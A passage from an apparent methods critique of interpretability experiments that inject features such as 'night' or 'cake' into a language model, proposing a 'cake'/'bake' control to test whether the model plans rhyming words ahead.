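- It is coherent up to that word. A Claude model judged this and agreed with the researchers on 80 per cent of a sample of 100.
- It has adapted the preceding words to suit the target. The researchers judged this by hand, because Claude's answers were unreliable.

In one success, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" in the original story, and with the "night" feature injected she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced "recurring dream" and "American dream". Larger models wrote the target and adapted the text more often, but their continuations were no more coherent. Even in the 14B model, only 10 per cent of the continuations met all three conditions.

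The 10 per cent figure is more useful than the rate of adaptation among the successes because it includes the failures. The researchers judged adaptation only in continuations that contained the target and made sense. A coherent story can hardly contain "night" without a phrase such as "in the night" or "that night", so this selection favours text that looks adapted. The researchers excluded continuations that matched the original up to the target. But in sampled text, "in the" will sometimes follow "a cat" by chance, and output bias would then produce "night", as it favours B in the invented example.

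A control would be to count how often "in the" appears in *all* the continuations, with the "night" feature and with the "dream" feature. If "in the" became more common only with "night", the feature would be changing the earlier words. Without that comparison, even the 10 per cent could include lines that fit the target by chance.

The adaptations are also short. "In the" and "recurring" come directly before the target, much as "an" comes directly before "accountant". None of the printed examples shows a story turning towards night several words before the target.

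### A test with "cake" and "bake"

If the earlier words fit the injected word better across all lines than they do without the intervention, the injection is probably doing more than making the last word likelier. The kind of change can help show what else it does. New articles, prepositions or word order suggest that the model is preparing for that word, whereas synonyms and related nouns could come from the topic. Neither the frequency nor the kind of change can show that the model prepares this way without an injection, or how long before the ending it settles on a word.

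A better test would use two targets with the same rhyme and the same topic but different grammar, such as "cake" and "bake". "Cake" suits a line that leads up to a noun, as in "she cut a slice of", and "bake" suits one that leads up to a verb, as in "the bread we used to". The experiment could have four steps:

1. Take first lines that rhyme with both words, for instance ones that end in "lake".
2. Inject "cake" or "bake" at the line break and let the model write five words, with both targets blocked.
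3. Remove the injection, recompute all activations from the text alone, and let the unmodified model finish each line many times.
4. Count the endings over all lines, including those that end in neither target.

The result would be a ratio of ratios:

(lines ending in "cake" / lines ending in "bake", after injecting "cake") ÷ (the same ratio, after injecting "bake")

Output bias should give a ratio of 1, because both targets are blocked while the model writes the five words. Stopping after five words also prevents the bias from affecting where the line ends. Altered input should also give 1, because the rhyme is the same. A bias towards words about kitchens and ovens would make both endings more likely, so most of its effect should cancel. Planning should give a ratio above 1. If 60 lines ended in "cake" and 10 in "bake" after the first injection, and 20 and 30 after the second, the ratio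 would be 9.

The feature might make "a" and "slice" more likely only because they often occur next to "cake". Such a bias should make "a" more likely throughout the line, while a plan should do so mainly where "a" leads to the ending. The researchers would therefore need to compare early and late positions, and repeat the test with more than five words.

The same method could test ordinary writing. Researchers could choose first lines after which the model often ends in "cake" by itself, set the "cake" feature at the line break to zero, and score the first five words as before. If "cake" then became less likely as an ending, relative to "bake", the model would have been using its own feature to prepare for the word.
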